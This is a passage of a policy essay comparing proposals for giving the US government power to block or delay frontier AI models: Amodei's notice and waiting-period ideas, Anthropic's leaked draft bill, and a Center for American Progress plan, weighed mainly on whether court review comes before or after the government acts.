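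Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a June essay that it was time to "go beyond transparency" (Quartz, 2026). He has since proposed that the government be able to block training or releases. He also proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic (Terry, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026).

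Officials can't block a training run they don't know about, or enforce a 90-day wait without knowing when a company finished one model and began using it to build another. Amodei's plan would therefore need earlier and more detailed notices than any American law now requires, including notices about models that never go on sale.

The details of a power to block models matter as much as whether it exists. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which leaked in October, would have let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and the harm met the same thresholds for deaths, injuries or damage as in California's SB 53. The Commerce Department would also have had to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could have suspended a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety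 advocates complained that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop than under the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic agreed to rewrite the part of the bill that would override state laws.

The Center for American Progress proposes giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose each use of that power, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overturn the decision. After what happened in June, this seems better than leaving officials to improvise. These rules would have forced the Commerce Department to explain its reasons and allowed Anthropic to dispute them in court.

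The two plans differ mainly in whether a judge decides before or after the government acts. Going to court first protects companies better, but a hearing takes at least days, and the agents at Hugging Face needed less than 13 hours. A prior hearing would suit a planned release much better than an emergency, if officials had learned of the model during training and had three months to gather evidence. Even then, under the wording of Anthropic's draft, a judge might rule that an unfinished model did not yet pose an imminent risk.
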